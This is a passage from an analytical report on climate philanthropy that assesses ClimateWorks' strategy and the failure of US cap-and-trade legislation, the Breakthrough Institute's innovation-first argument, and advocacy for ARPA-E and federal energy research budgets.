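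For the rest of the grid, ClimateWorks built a network of regional foundations and expert bodies. The foundations, staffed mainly by people who knew local politics, made grants and ran campaigns in places such as Europe, India and China. The expert bodies, which employed many former regulators, supplied technical detail. For instance, the International Council on Clean Transportation adapted its American analysis of car efficiency for Europe, and the European Climate Foundation used the work to answer the industry's claims about cost. In 2012 the European Commission proposed a limit of 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre for new cars by 2020.

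### Copenhagen and the Senate

The Kyoto Protocol, an international climate agreement, had targets that ran to 2012. Design to Win called a treaty to replace it the "most highly leveraged opportunity" because one deal would affect so many countries and industries. The consultants were also confident that the United States and the European Union would put a price on carbon, and thought only its timing and form were uncertain.

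This confidence affected their advice. If a law is certain to pass, advocates should spend their effort on making it strong, and the consultants warned donors against "off-ramps" such as safety valves, which typically put a ceiling on the price of permits. But a legislator worried about energy bills may vote for a cap only if it has a ceiling, so the same advice could lose votes when passage is in doubt. The consultants did recommend educating voters and building broad coalitions, but they had mostly assumed that the politics favored them.

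ClimateWorks spent heavily on both campaigns. Together with Hewlett, Packard, the Energy Foundation and the Sea Change Foundation, it made major grants to national environmental organisations and policy groups, according to *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla”*.

The House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey cap-and-trade bill in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212. The Senate had not voted on it when governments met in Copenhagen that December. The American negotiators offered an emissions cut in line with the House bill, but they couldn't promise that the bill would become law. The summit ended with a short political accord instead of a binding treaty. In July 2010, Senate leaders gave up on cap and trade without bringing it to a vote.

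The two campaigns were therefore closely linked, and donors who paid for both had spread their risk much less than it might seem. Other governments had less reason to accept strict limits while the United States had none, and American opponents of the bill could say that China had none either. Design to Win had advised donors against trying to persuade China and India to adopt caps, describing that as an "uphill climb", although it supported including both countries in the treaty.

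At the end of 2010 the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a family foundation that funded climate work, reviewed its programme and concluded that it, too, was a long way from where it had expected to be. Its lessons included the need for better communication about climate science, more encouragement for the White House to lead and "less groupthink around policy options".

### The case study and the three billion tons

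Hewlett and Packard commissioned a case study of ClimateWorks' first years from Gayle Peterson, a co-founder of the consultancy pfc Social Impact Advisors. *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla"* describes the 64-page study as unusually candid. Peterson found that ClimateWorks had no clear structure, failed to attract other funders, and was poor at collaborating and listening to criticism. She also criticised ClimateWorks' approach as reductionist because it didn't allow for changing attitudes or outside events. Peterson later called ClimateWorks "a billion-dollar bet that went bust" and said the organisation had "imploded".

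Most of these faults concern management and don't explain the defeat in the Senate. A better-run ClimateWorks might have raised more money and heard more warnings, but it would have faced the same senators. The criticism of the strategy seems more important. The Sudoku represented the world as a set of available emission cuts, and it didn't account for a recession or a political party changing its position. Hewlett and Packard had approved that strategy before they commissioned the study, so they share responsibility for it.

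A second review, also commissioned by Hewlett, was much more favorable. In February 2012 the consultancy David Gardiner & Associates examined the emission cuts that ClimateWorks had claimed. According to ClimateWorks' summary, the review found that the network had contributed to policies that would cut emissions by about 3 billion tons in 2020 if governments fully carried them out. ClimateWorks estimated that the world needed to cut 14 billion tons that year. The word "contributed" leaves open how much of the 3 billion tons was due to the grants.

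ClimateWorks counted successes generously in its highlights for 2011. They include American fuel economy standards and an efficiency programme that China had extended from 1,000 industrial enterprises to more than 10,000. ClimateWorks funded expert groups in both fields. The highlights also include a 75 percent fall in Brazilian deforestation, measured from 2004, four years before ClimateWorks existed. Design to Win had attributed an early part of that fall to government action and low soy prices.

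The two verdicts are compatible. Peterson judged an organisation that had lost its largest campaigns and much of its founders' confidence, while the Gardiner review counted the tons of emissions avoided. The network's more plausible successes came from rules for cars and factories, which attract less public attention than a national cap on emissions and don't need sixty votes in the Senate.

### Why cap and trade failed

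The best-known explanation for the defeat comes from the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol, who argued in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that the bill's supporters had no organised public behind them. Several large environmental groups had joined with major companies in the United States Climate Action Partnership to agree on the outline of a bill before taking it to Congress. They expected business support to win over moderate legislators from both parties. By 2009, though, Republican politicians had more to fear from conservative activists and primary voters than to gain from the companies. The environmental groups had advertising and favourable polls, but few organised supporters in the states whose senators they needed.

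Skocpol tested this by comparing the bill with health care reform, which became law in 2010 under the same president and Congress. Health reformers also bargained with industry, but they had built a national coalition with unions and community groups that could put pressure on legislators in their own states and districts. For the next attempt, she suggested returning the money from permits to households, so ordinary people would have a reason to defend the law.

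In *The Too Polite Revolution* (2013), the journalists Petra Bartosiewicz and Marissa Miley similarly argued that the large environmental groups had relied too much on negotiating with companies and politicians and had neglected the grassroots. Their criticism was close to Mark Dowie's earlier complaint about the Energy Foundation. Other critics blamed the high cost of clean energy and said donors should have paid for innovation first.

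The recession is the obvious alternative explanation for part of the failure, since unemployment was near 10 percent when the Senate was considering climate legislation. It can't explain all of it, because the House passed the bill and Congress passed health reform in the same conditions. But the recession may have hurt cap and trade more than health reform, because cap and trade would have raised energy prices while health reform offered people insurance, and voters worried about their jobs are likely to mind higher prices more.

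Senate rules also hurt the cap-and-trade bill. Most bills need sixty votes to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a vote by refusing to end debate. Health reform got exactly sixty in December 2009, all from Democrats and their independent allies. Cap and trade also needed Republican votes, because some Democrats came from states that depended on coal or heavy industry. The bill would have had a much better chance if it had needed only a simple majority. Stronger local groups might have won over some of those Democrats, but couldn't have changed their states' dependence on these industries.

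Organised opposition fits easily with Skocpol's account, since she was partly explaining why the opponents had more influence. emLab's estimate of how much lobbying hurt the bill suggests that the opponents' money had an effect, but we can't infer from it whether local organising would have offset that effect.

Skocpol's comparison explains well why a bargain among insiders could not produce sixty votes. Her case for organising the public is weaker, because it rests largely on one other bill, which differed in its benefits, its costs and where they fell. The Energy Foundation's use of grassroots campaigners in Texas lends her case some support, but the groups there had been working for years before their opportunity came. Donors who read Skocpol in 2013 could apply her advice to the next bill, but to have an organised public in 2009 they would have had to start funding it well before Design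 to Win appeared.

The campaign may have been worth funding even though the bill was defeated. emLab estimated that a 13-point drop in the bill's chances had an expected social cost of $60 billion, which implies that the whole bill was worth about $460 billion. On that valuation, a $100 million campaign would have been worthwhile if it raised the chance of passage by just about 0.02 percentage points. Skocpol's criticism is serious because it suggests that the money may have had almost no effect on the senators who mattered, in which case the campaign didn't achieve even that small increase.

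### The redesign of 2012

Charlotte Pera became ClimateWorks' president in 2012 and changed the organisation's role considerably. She had worked for the Energy Foundation in the United States and China and had helped to start two organisations in ClimateWorks' network. In November 2012, about twenty people from the three founding foundations met at Hewlett to decide what to do next. Their meeting became the Funders Table, an informal group in which large climate donors compare plans. By 2020 it had members from roughly twenty institutions in the United States and Europe.

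ClimateWorks originally wanted every new donor to follow its strategy. After the redesign, it set up a database of who was funding what and made grants to fill gaps left by other funders, especially in work that crossed borders. Pera said the aim was for funders to learn and plan together without necessarily sharing "exactly the same vision". In 2015, for example, ClimateWorks started a group on electric vehicles, which grew to 70 members across 50 organisations.

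ClimateWorks went on paying its long-standing affiliates because its leaders thought the affiliates wouldn't share information otherwise. *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla”* quotes Larry Kramer, Hewlett's president and a ClimateWorks board member, as saying, "That turned out not to be true." Outsiders continued to complain that the network was closed to them.

The goal of cutting as many tons as possible by 2030 lasted several years longer than the Sudoku. In 2017, after former Obama administration officials had joined the foundations' staffs, ClimateWorks and its funders began planning for net zero emissions by 2050 instead. Kramer recalled that this brought up whole areas they had been ignoring. A technology that would cut almost nothing by 2030 could matter a great deal by 2050, and ClimateWorks began working on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

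## The argument for putting innovation first, 2004 to 2015

The critics who blamed the defeat of cap and trade on the high cost of clean energy had begun making their case years before the Senate gave up. The best known were Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus, who had worked for most of the leading American environmental organisations and who founded the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank in Oakland, California. They wanted governments to spend heavily on making clean energy cheap and to rely less on laws that made fossil fuels expensive. This would take far more money than any foundation could afford, so for donors their advice amounted to funding advocacy for government spending on innovation.

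### From political vision to price target

In *The Death of Environmentalism* (2004), Shellenberger and Nordhaus wrote that foundations and green groups had put hundreds of millions of dollars into fighting global warming over fifteen years and had "strikingly little to show for it". They had interviewed more than 25 of the movement's leaders and funders, including Hal Harvey and Eric Heitz of the Energy Foundation's founding team. Heitz predicted a "serious federal carbon regime" within five years, but Congress never created one.

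In "The Death of Environmentalism" (2004), Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus mainly criticised environmental groups' political strategy. They argued that these groups would label a problem environmental, devise a technical remedy such as cap and trade, and then try to sell it to legislators, without asking whether the campaign would leave them stronger if the bill lost. Shellenberger and Nordhaus instead proposed the New Apollo Project, a ten-year programme of investment in clean energy intended to create millions of jobs and free the United States from oil. They favoured it chiefly because it could attract allies, especially trade unions and working-class voters. David Hawkins of the Natural Resources Defense Council told them his group was "positive publicly" about Apollo but did not favour it as policy, because it set no binding limits.

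They released the essay at a meeting in October 2004, according to *Don't Fear the Reapers* in Grist, which invited four movement leaders to reply. One was Carl Pope of the Sierra Club, a co-chair of the alliance promoting Apollo. Pope (2004) addressed his reply, *There Is Something Different About Global Warming*, to "Environmental Grant-Maker", so he evidently thought the essay might affect who got grants.

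By 2008 the argument was mainly about cost. In *Fast, Clean, & Cheap*, Shellenberger, Nordhaus and colleagues (2008) argued that a high carbon price would provoke a backlash from voters and industry, while a low one would encourage efficiency and gas-fired plants but leave solar power and carbon capture too expensive. They proposed a modest carbon price and $300 billion of public investment over ten years to bring the price of clean energy down to that of coal and gas.

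After the Copenhagen summit, *The Hartwell Paper* (Prins, Galiana and colleagues, 2010), whose fourteen authors included Shellenberger and Nordhaus, extended the case to international policy. It argued that governments should pursue goals such as energy access and clean air for their own sake, and treat emission cuts as a side benefit. It proposed funding energy research with a low carbon tax reserved for that purpose. The Breakthrough Institute's *Post-Partisan Power* (2010) called for raising federal spending on energy innovation from about $4 billion to $25 billion a year.

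The Breakthrough Institute's *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), by eighteen authors, gives the broadest version of the position. Ecomodernism holds that people can best protect nature by depending on it less, through dense cities, intensive farming and energy sources that need little land. On this view, cutting emissions is "fundamentally a technological challenge". *Post-environmentalism*, a critical history by Kallis and Bliss, traces these ideas to the San Francisco Bay Area in the mid-2000s and describes them as a rejection of limits.

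### Who paid for it

The Nathan Cummings Foundation of New York, a funder of the environmental movement, supported much of this work. It paid for the research behind *Fast, Clean, & Cheap* and contributed to the Hartwell meeting. Peter Teague, who directed its environment programme, wrote the foreword to the 2004 essay. The Breakthrough Institute also had support from Rachel Pritzker, an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune who signed the manifesto.

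The Hartwell meeting also had two industry sponsors, the Japan Iron and Steel Federation and the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. Hiroyuki Tezuka, one of the paper's co-authors, represented the steel federation, and the paper includes a case study that presents the Japanese steel industry as an example of best practice. Prins notes that the funders did not necessarily endorse the text. Their involvement is still a reason to be wary of the case study, though the paper's argument about energy costs doesn't depend on it.

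### The five premises

The argument rests on five claims:

1. Voters will not accept much dearer energy.
2. Poorer countries will use far more energy, whatever rich countries ask of them.
3. Existing clean technologies cost too much, or can't grow enough, to meet that demand.
4. Public investment can bring their cost down.
5. Spending of this kind can win support from both parties.

### Voters and energy prices

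Shellenberger and colleagues cited polls showing that, in 2006, 81 percent of Americans opposed higher taxes on electricity to encourage conservation, and 68 percent opposed higher taxes on gasoline. The polls also showed that, despite years of publicity, the share of people who worried at least a fair amount about warming rose only from 63 percent in 1989 to 65 percent in 2007.

But the same authors cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans would pay higher fuel taxes if the money went to research on renewable energy. Voters have also put up with price increases that they may not have noticed. For example, most state renewable standards have survived despite the price increases that Greenstone and Nath found. Advocates of putting innovation first reply that the increase has to stay small and pay for something people want, which is why *The Hartwell Paper* favored a low, dedicated tax.

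Prins and colleagues cited India, which in 2010 put a levy of 50 rupees a ton on coal to finance clean energy research. They hoped that reserving the money for this purpose would stop politicians from diverting it. But the Indian government, which raised the levy several times, spent only part of the proceeds on clean energy, and in 2017 it replaced the levy with one that compensated the states for a tax reform.

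British Columbia is the best counterexample to the first premise, though a temporary one. Premier Gordon Campbell introduced a carbon tax in 2008, when he was 20 points ahead of the opposition. An adviser on the tax recalls in *We Must Price Carbon Emissions* that he learned "first-hand" why politicians who back carbon pricing often lose office. Campbell won the next election anyway, and the consumer tax lasted until 2025, when the province ended it as Canada dropped its national one.

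Jenkins's *Why Carbon Pricing Falls Short* (2019) found that governments around the world set carbon prices too low, and attributes this to political constraints and the way the costs fall on different groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Costs Come First in a Reset Climate Agenda* reports survey evidence that even Democrats rank energy cost and reliable supply slightly ahead of climate effects, while Republicans and independents rank them far ahead. The premise that raising energy costs is politically unworkable holds for carbon prices high enough to replace fossil fuels on their own, but not for every measure that raises a bill.

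### Energy use in poorer countries

The Hartwell authors set out the second premise with the Kaya identity, which splits emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (emissions ÷ energy)

No government will campaign on shrinking its population or its economy, so emissions cuts have to come from using energy more efficiently and making it cleaner. Prins and colleagues expected world energy use to triple by 2050. If emissions must halve by then, emissions per unit of energy have to fall by 83 percent (the paper gives 87). If energy use only doubles, they have to fall by 75 percent. In either case, they argued, the world needs to replace nearly all of its fossil fuel supply.

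They overestimated the growth. Tripling in forty years requires growth of 2.8 percent a year, and the actual rate since 2010 has been closer to 1.5 percent. But even at 1.5 percent, emissions per unit of energy would have to fall by about 72 percent, so the error hardly affects the conclusion.

Supporters of cap and trade had a different objection. Senator Barbara Boxer expected India and China to follow if the United States led. China did later start a national emissions trading system for its power sector, although Congress had passed no cap. In 2008, Shellenberger and colleagues had allowed that China might price carbon, but they thought the price would be too low to replace coal and that China would move faster if its own firms profited from clean energy. This was a good forecast, since China went on to dominate solar panel manufacturing and install more panels than any other country.

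### What clean power cost in 2008

For the third premise, Shellenberger and colleagues used government forecasts of what new American power plants would cost in 2010 to calculate the carbon price at which each technology could compete with coal.

| Source | Cost (cents per kWh) | Carbon price needed ($ per ton of CO2) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 4.84 | 0 |
| Geothermal | 6.19 | 8 |
| Wind | 6.67 | 13 |
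| Solar thermal | 14.22 | 92 |
| Solar panels | 25.83 | 220 |

A coal plant emits about a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so every $10 per ton on the carbon price adds roughly one cent to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. Every row except solar panels seems to subtract a higher coal cost than the one shown. With the coal cost shown, wind would need a carbon price of about $19 per ton.

Congress was considering prices of $7 to $12. At that level, solar panels were far from competitive, but wind was fairly close. The table therefore shows that solar power needed a breakthrough and wind needed only modest help, which is a narrower claim than the paper's. The authors replied that wind also requires storage and new power lines, which the table leaves out.

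Design to Win had estimated that most of the necessary cuts would cost less than $100 a ton. Shellenberger and colleagues cited a price of about $100 a ton until 2030 for very deep cuts in the United States. The two camps roughly agreed on the cost, but ClimateWorks' planners thought governments could get people to pay it.

Costs then fell quickly. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new solar plants became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2023, and electricity from onshore wind about 70 percent cheaper. Battery pack prices also fell by around 90 percent. In 2015, *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* still doubted that most forms of renewable energy could power the world. It made an exception for highly efficient solar cells, which it said would need "substantial innovation" and cheap storage. Its doubts about wind and biofuels concerned land use as well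 as price, and cheaper turbines don't reduce the amount of land needed.

### Research or deployment?

The fall in costs fits the fourth premise, that public money can make clean energy cheap. It is less clear which kind of public money lowered costs, and this matters to a donor deciding whether to advocate for research budgets or deployment policy.

Shellenberger and colleagues relied repeatedly on the doctoral dissertation of Gregory Nemet, an energy policy scholar, who estimated that the best level of public spending on energy research was $11 billion to $32 billion a year. In his later history, *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), Nemet divided the credit among several countries, none of whose contributions would have been enough alone. American researchers developed the early technology, Japan supported niche markets, German subsidies created mass demand, and Chinese manufacturers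 built huge factories.

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) used a model of how solar modules are made to break down the fall in their cost from 1980 to 2012. They found that public and private research together contributed most over the whole period, but that larger factories became nearly as important after 2001. They concluded that policies that expanded the market played a key role, partly because growing sales led companies to do more research. For lithium-ion batteries, Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) attributed more than half of the fall in cost to research, mainly in chemistry and materials, and the next largest share to larger-scale production.

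Both innovation advocates and supporters of subsidies could cite these two studies. If a German subsidy leads a manufacturer to build a better laboratory, the resulting savings count as research in the breakdown, even though deployment policy paid for the laboratory. The studies also can't show how cheap solar panels would be today if governments had spent the subsidy money on public laboratories instead.

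The Breakthrough Institute's position was less consistent than the label "innovation first" suggests. Its best historical examples were of governments guaranteeing a market for a new technology. American government purchases in the 1960s cut the price of a microchip from $1,000 to between $20 and $30 in about five years, and Danish subsidies of $1.3 billion built a wind industry that later earned more than that every year. The 2008 plan also included a ten-year commitment to buy down the price of solar power.

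Two years later, the Breakthrough Institute and its partners criticised governments for "subsidizing existing technologies hoping that as they scale up, costs will decline". Germany was doing this, and costs did decline. The Hartwell Paper similarly treated the backlash against German solar subsidies as a warning. It was right that the policy was expensive. German customers paid well over €100 billion for it, and buyers of cheap panels in other countries got much of the benefit. The 2010 report proposed a scheme that paid only for falling costs, which might have achieved the same for less, but no country tried one on that scale.

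Critics of public investment cited the American synthetic fuels programme, corn ethanol and a Clinton-era partnership with carmakers as failures. Shellenberger and colleagues conceded that such investment "has failed as often as it has succeeded" but argued that failures are normal in innovation. That argument is reasonable if the successes are large enough to outweigh the failures, as they clearly were with solar power.

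*Can Wind and Solar Solve Climate Change?* reviews a book by the geographer Brett Christophers, who argues that neither pricing carbon nor making clean energy cheap will be enough to deploy renewables quickly. He thinks developers build when they expect a profit, and cheap electricity can leave them with very little. His argument challenges both carbon taxes and innovation policy, and supports much heavier government intervention.

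### Nuclear power and carbon capture

Two technologies that innovation-first advocates favoured have done much worse than solar. The Breakthrough Institute's manifesto called nuclear fission the only zero-carbon technology with a demonstrated ability to meet most of a modern economy's energy needs. The institute doubted that existing designs would spread fast enough, and hoped for a new generation of safer, cheaper reactors.

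The Liberal Patriot's *Pragmatic Politics for Energy Abundance* blames American regulators in part for nuclear power's stagnation. In nearly fifty years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had issued only one licence for a new reactor that later operated commercially. The article also blames the opening of electricity markets to competition, because utilities could no longer charge customers for the cost of building large plants. If the article is right, the restructuring that helped wind developers in Texas made nuclear plants harder to finance elsewhere.

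Reactors were expensive even when regulators approved them. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than double the original budget. No advanced design has yet proved able to sell cheap power in the United States. The best example of success cited for nuclear power is France, where the state built dozens of fairly standard reactors for energy security. That was mass deployment of an existing technology, and The Hartwell Paper drew the lesson that governments must buy new technology as well as fund research. Nuclear advocates can also argue that donors hardly tried, since foundations gave the field very little.

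Opinion has moved towards nuclear power even though its costs have not improved. In an essay for the Carbon Tax Center (2026), which campaigns for carbon pricing, someone who co-wrote a new study of American reactor costs describes how he went from doubting nuclear power to supporting it.

Carbon capture has a poor record too. Shellenberger and colleagues wanted public investment in it, and Design to Win projected that it would avoid 1.3 billion tons of emissions a year by 2030. Plants around the world can now capture about 50 million tons a year, or 4 percent of that, and much of this comes from processing natural gas. Both camps overestimated carbon capture, so its record doesn't favour either side. But it suggests that public money works better on mass-produced products than on large plants built one at a time.

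### Support from both parties

*Post-Partisan Power* was meant to show that the fifth premise could work in practice. Shellenberger and Nordhaus wrote it with Steven Hayward of the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and Mark Muro of the centrist Brookings Institution. An AEI participant says in the Washington Examiner's *Power Surge* that the group formed partly because its members agreed that cap and trade was a defective idea and that subsidies for existing alternative energy were wasteful. They agreed more easily on what they opposed than on who would pay $25 billion a year. Their options included higher oil royalties, a surcharge on electricity and a very low carbon price, and they admitted that each would bother somebody.

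The authors' institutions were less committed to the plan. The Brookings Institution's *Climate and Energy Policy Reset* describes it as reflecting some of the views of one scholar. In Discover's *The Energy Wonk Fight Is Missing a Key Player*, a blogger complained that the American Enterprise Institute had stayed out of a dispute between the Breakthrough Institute and the Heritage Foundation, a larger conservative think tank. Levi, in *Digging into the “Post-Partisan Power” Study*, considered most of the report smart but sympathised with critics who thought it exaggerated both its bipartisanship and what innovation could do without policies that raise demand.

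The Breakthrough Institute also cited polls in which 65 to 90 percent of Americans supported cheaper, cleaner energy technology. In 2004 Shellenberger and Nordhaus had criticised environmentalists for relying on such polls, because public support for their proposals was wide but "frighteningly shallow". Support for research funding may be shallow too. Few voters will punish a senator for cutting a research budget, and Skocpol's point about organised supporters applies to research funding as much as to cap and trade.

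Congress did not adopt the $25 billion plan, but some bipartisan support for energy innovation lasted. In 2020 Congress passed a large energy innovation law with votes from both parties, and Donald Trump signed it. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a bill to speed up nuclear licensing. The federal government still cut energy research in 2025. Both parties seem willing to support innovation when it costs little or concerns nuclear power, but less so when a new administration wants to cut spending.

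Supporters of Joe Biden's climate programme had much bigger hopes for public investment. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, expected industrial strategy to create jobs in many regions and so "build bipartisan political demand" for further emission cuts. No Republican voted for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the main law in that programme, and Congress repealed part of it in 2025.

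### How it differs from opposing climate policy

Opponents of climate laws could quote the Breakthrough Institute against cap and trade, and its emphasis on future technology gave politicians a respectable reason to delay limits on emissions. But the institute accepted that warming was dangerous, wanted a price on carbon and called for one of the largest energy research programmes in American history. *Post-Partisan Power* criticised conservatives who treated global warming as a conspiracy and passed off slogans about drilling as energy policy. Opposing both emission limits and the $25 billion for research is therefore inconsistent with the innovation-first argument.

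The founders have since changed their views and parted ways. In their 2011 speech *The Long Death of Environmentalism*, Shellenberger and Nordhaus blamed fantasies about green jobs for cutting short the rethinking they had called for, although their own Apollo plan had promised millions of jobs. Shellenberger later left the institute to campaign for nuclear power. In *Apocalypse Never* (2020), he attacked climate alarm and was much more hostile to wind and solar energy than before.

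Nordhaus, who stayed, imagined in 2019 a president who declared a climate emergency and limited drivers to one tank of gas a month, to explore what taking the word "emergency" seriously would mean. In a 2025 essay, *Why I Stopped Being a Climate Catastrophist*, he withdrew his earlier warnings of catastrophe, partly because he now expected about 3 degrees of warming or less this century. The 2008 paper had called for $300 billion to avert catastrophic warming, so his change of view weakens one reason for the original plan. Cheap energy, cleaner air and nuclear power can still justify public spending on innovation, though perhaps a smaller programme.

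## Campaigns for public energy research budgets and ARPA-E

When the Breakthrough Institute and its partners asked for $25 billion a year in 2010, the United States already had an agency of the kind they wanted. The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) is a small part of the Department of Energy that funds early, high-risk energy technology. Climate donors had very little to do with its creation, though it can look like the great success of innovation advocacy. They later paid for campaigns to enlarge the public energy research budget, which mostly fell short, and for efforts to protect it, which are harder to judge.

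### A plan to keep America competitive

In early 2005 the leaders of the National Academies, private bodies that advise the US government on science, were worried that the country was losing its lead in technology. Senator Lamar Alexander, a Republican, asked them what Congress should do. He and Senator Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat, made the request formal that May, and two members of the House, one from each party, added their own. The Academies paid for the study themselves, according to the preface of their report, *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* (2007).

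Norman Augustine, the retired head of Lockheed Martin, chaired the twenty-member committee. Its members included the chief executives of Exxon Mobil and DuPont, and the physicist Steven Chu, who ran the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory. The members' listed affiliations include one private foundation, in Dallas, but no environmental group or climate funder. The committee finished within weeks and released its report in October 2005.

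One of the committee's twenty proposals was an energy agency modelled on DARPA, the defence research agency whose projects led to the internet. A small staff, replaced every three or four years, would pay outside teams to try ideas that industry considered too risky. The agency would do no research itself. The committee proposed a budget of $300 million in the first year, rising to $1 billion a year within five or six years.

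Newspapers ran more than a hundred editorials and opinion pieces on the National Academies' report *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* in the weeks after its release, nearly all favourable, according to the 2010 follow-up, *Rising Above the Gathering Storm, Revisited*. The American Institute of Physics' *ARPA-E Gains Momentum* (2007) reported that the Bush administration was less keen on ARPA-E and raised questions about it in letters to Congress. Congress created the agency anyway in August 2007, in the America COMPETES Act.

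This law only authorised the money, which Congress normally has to provide through a separate vote each year, called an appropriation. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency* records that the Act authorised $300 million for 2008, but Congress appropriated nothing. The administration then requested nothing for 2009 and took no steps to open the agency, so for about eighteen months ARPA-E existed in law but did not operate.

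The recession that made cap and trade harder to pass also gave ARPA-E its start. The stimulus law of February 2009 gave the agency $400 million, and the ordinary budget added $15 million. Chu, who had testified in support of the agency in 2006, was by then energy secretary. When ARPA-E invited proposals that spring, it received 3,700 short papers and chose 37 projects.

Groups funded by climate philanthropists may have lobbied for the Act or the stimulus money, but the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) doesn't mention any in its account of the agency's origins. The known causes also seem sufficient without them. Two senators wanted a list of proposals, a committee of prominent executives and scientists provided one, and Congress was looking for things to fund in a recession. A donor estimating climate philanthropy's counterfactual impact on the agency's creation should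 start from a figure near zero.

### The business leaders' campaign

The American Energy Innovation Council was the best-known group that campaigned for larger research budgets. It formed in 2010, after ARPA-E had made its first grants, so it did not help create the agency. Its seven founding members were the venture capitalist John Doerr and six current or former heads of large companies, including Bill Gates and Jeff Immelt of General Electric. Two of them, Norman Augustine and Charles Holliday of DuPont, had served on the committee that proposed ARPA-E.

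The American Energy Innovation Council's *A Business Plan for America's Energy Future* asked the government to spend $16 billion a year on clean energy innovation, up from about $5 billion. This included $1 billion a year for ARPA-E and $20 billion over ten years for large pilot plants, such as advanced nuclear reactors and coal plants with carbon capture. The paper noted that energy companies spent 0.3 percent of their sales on research, compared with 18.7 percent for drug companies. Some council members had a stake in the outcome. Gates, for instance, had already backed TerraPower, a company developing an advanced reactor.

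The council got its staff from the Bipartisan Policy Center, which four former Senate leaders had founded in 2007, and from ClimateWorks, the foundation behind much of the cap-and-trade campaign. ClimateWorks probably saw no conflict between that campaign and one for research budgets. The executives wrote that "innovation without implementation has no value" and wanted policies to raise demand for new technology as well as money for research, so they were closer to the economists who recommend both than to the critics who would put research first. By late 2011, the American Institute of Physics was describing the Bipartisan Policy Center as the council's host and source of staff.

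Holliday presented the plan to the House science committee in September 2010 (Holliday, 2010). Three months later Congress renewed the COMPETES Act and authorised $300 million for ARPA-E in 2011, less than a third of what the executives wanted. It then appropriated $180 million.

The executives on the American Energy Innovation Council called their recommendations "largely unfulfilled" in *Catalyzing Ingenuity* (2011). Four years later they repeated several of them, according to MIT Technology Review's *U.S. Commitment to Energy Research Still Insufficient, Say Business Leaders*. In *The Power of Innovation* (2017), the council still asked for $1 billion for ARPA-E but added a minimum of $300 million, the amount Augustine's committee had wanted for the agency's first year.

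Other advocates worked on the same budgets, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Third Way, a centre-left think tank, promoted nuclear power and public investment, mainly to Democrats. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that began by campaigning against pollution from coal plants, moved into carbon capture and advanced reactors. All three rely on donations, and ITIF's come partly from companies. Charity advisers later recommended some of this work to donors. The groups supported many of the same provisions, so it is hard to divide credit for any budget increase between them.

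### Mission Innovation and the Energy Act of 2020

The campaign for public research money became international in November 2015. At the opening of the Paris climate conference, twenty governments launched Mission Innovation and pledged to double their spending on clean energy research within five years. Gates had urged them to do so, and he announced a coalition of private investors the same day. The United States pledged to go from about $6.4 billion a year to $12.8 billion by 2021.

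The Trump administration dropped the goal of doubling spending and proposed deep cuts, but Congress kept raising energy research budgets. In 2020, ITIF and researchers at Columbia University estimated federal spending on energy innovation at just under $9 billion a year and called for $25 billion by 2025. Spending seems to have risen by around 40 percent instead of doubling, though this estimate and the earlier baseline may not cover exactly the same programmes.

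The Energy Act of 2020, which Trump signed that December as part of a much larger spending law, was the innovation advocates' broadest success. It authorised programmes for advanced reactors, carbon capture and energy storage, among other things, and set rising targets for ARPA-E's budget. Again, this only authorised the spending, but the following year Congress passed an infrastructure law that paid for many of the demonstration projects. That law and later ones gave the Energy Department about $27 billion for large clean energy projects from 2022 to 2026, according to the GAO, the federal audit office. This five-year total was more than the executives had requested for ten years.

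| Target | What Congress provided |
|---|---|
| $1 billion a year for ARPA-E, proposed in 2005 | $180–306 million a year from 2011 to 2017, $460 million in 2025, $350 million in 2026 |
| $16 billion a year for energy innovation, proposed in 2010 | Just under $9 billion in 2020; perhaps $14 billion a year from 2022, counting demonstration plants |
| $12.8 billion in 2021, under Mission Innovation | About $9 billion |
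| About $760 million for ARPA-E in 2025, under the Energy Act | $460 million |
| $25 billion a year by 2025, proposed in 2020 | Perhaps $14 billion, counting demonstration plants |

The $14 billion figure adds a fifth of the $27 billion each year to ordinary research budgets, which are assumed to have stayed near their 2020 level. It is worth about $10 billion in 2010 dollars, so the country was still well short of the executives' target. ARPA-E's $460 million budget in 2025 was worth roughly $300 million in 2007 dollars, so after sixteen years the agency had barely reached its intended starting budget.

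Total spending is also hard to measure. For 2010, the executives' first report gives $5.1 billion for energy research, development and demonstration, while their second, as the American Institute of Physics describes it, gives $2.1 billion for research and development. The longer trend is clearer. Federal spending on energy research peaked around 1980, after the oil crises, and then fell by well over half, so the increases of the 2010s were partly a recovery.

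Congress funded ARPA-E and the demonstration programme in a similar way. It first passed a law describing each programme, then provided the money when it was spending heavily for other reasons. If this is the usual pattern, donors may achieve more by having a detailed, bipartisan proposal ready than by asking for a slightly larger budget each year, though the timing would depend on events they can't control.

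### Did ARPA-E work?

For a donor, the value of a bigger ARPA-E budget depends on what the agency achieves with the money. The evidence on this is better than for most programmes that climate donors have supported, but it doesn't establish a return per dollar.

The 2007 law required an early review, which the National Academies published in 2017. The review committee examined agency data, interviewed staff and wrote case studies of projects, and it saw no sign that the agency was failing. About half of the funded teams had published results in scientific journals, 13 percent had obtained patents, and a quarter had attracted further funding. Unusually, ARPA-E lets programme directors overrule reviewers' scores, and the committee found that projects chosen this way did at least as well as those that would have been chosen by score alone.

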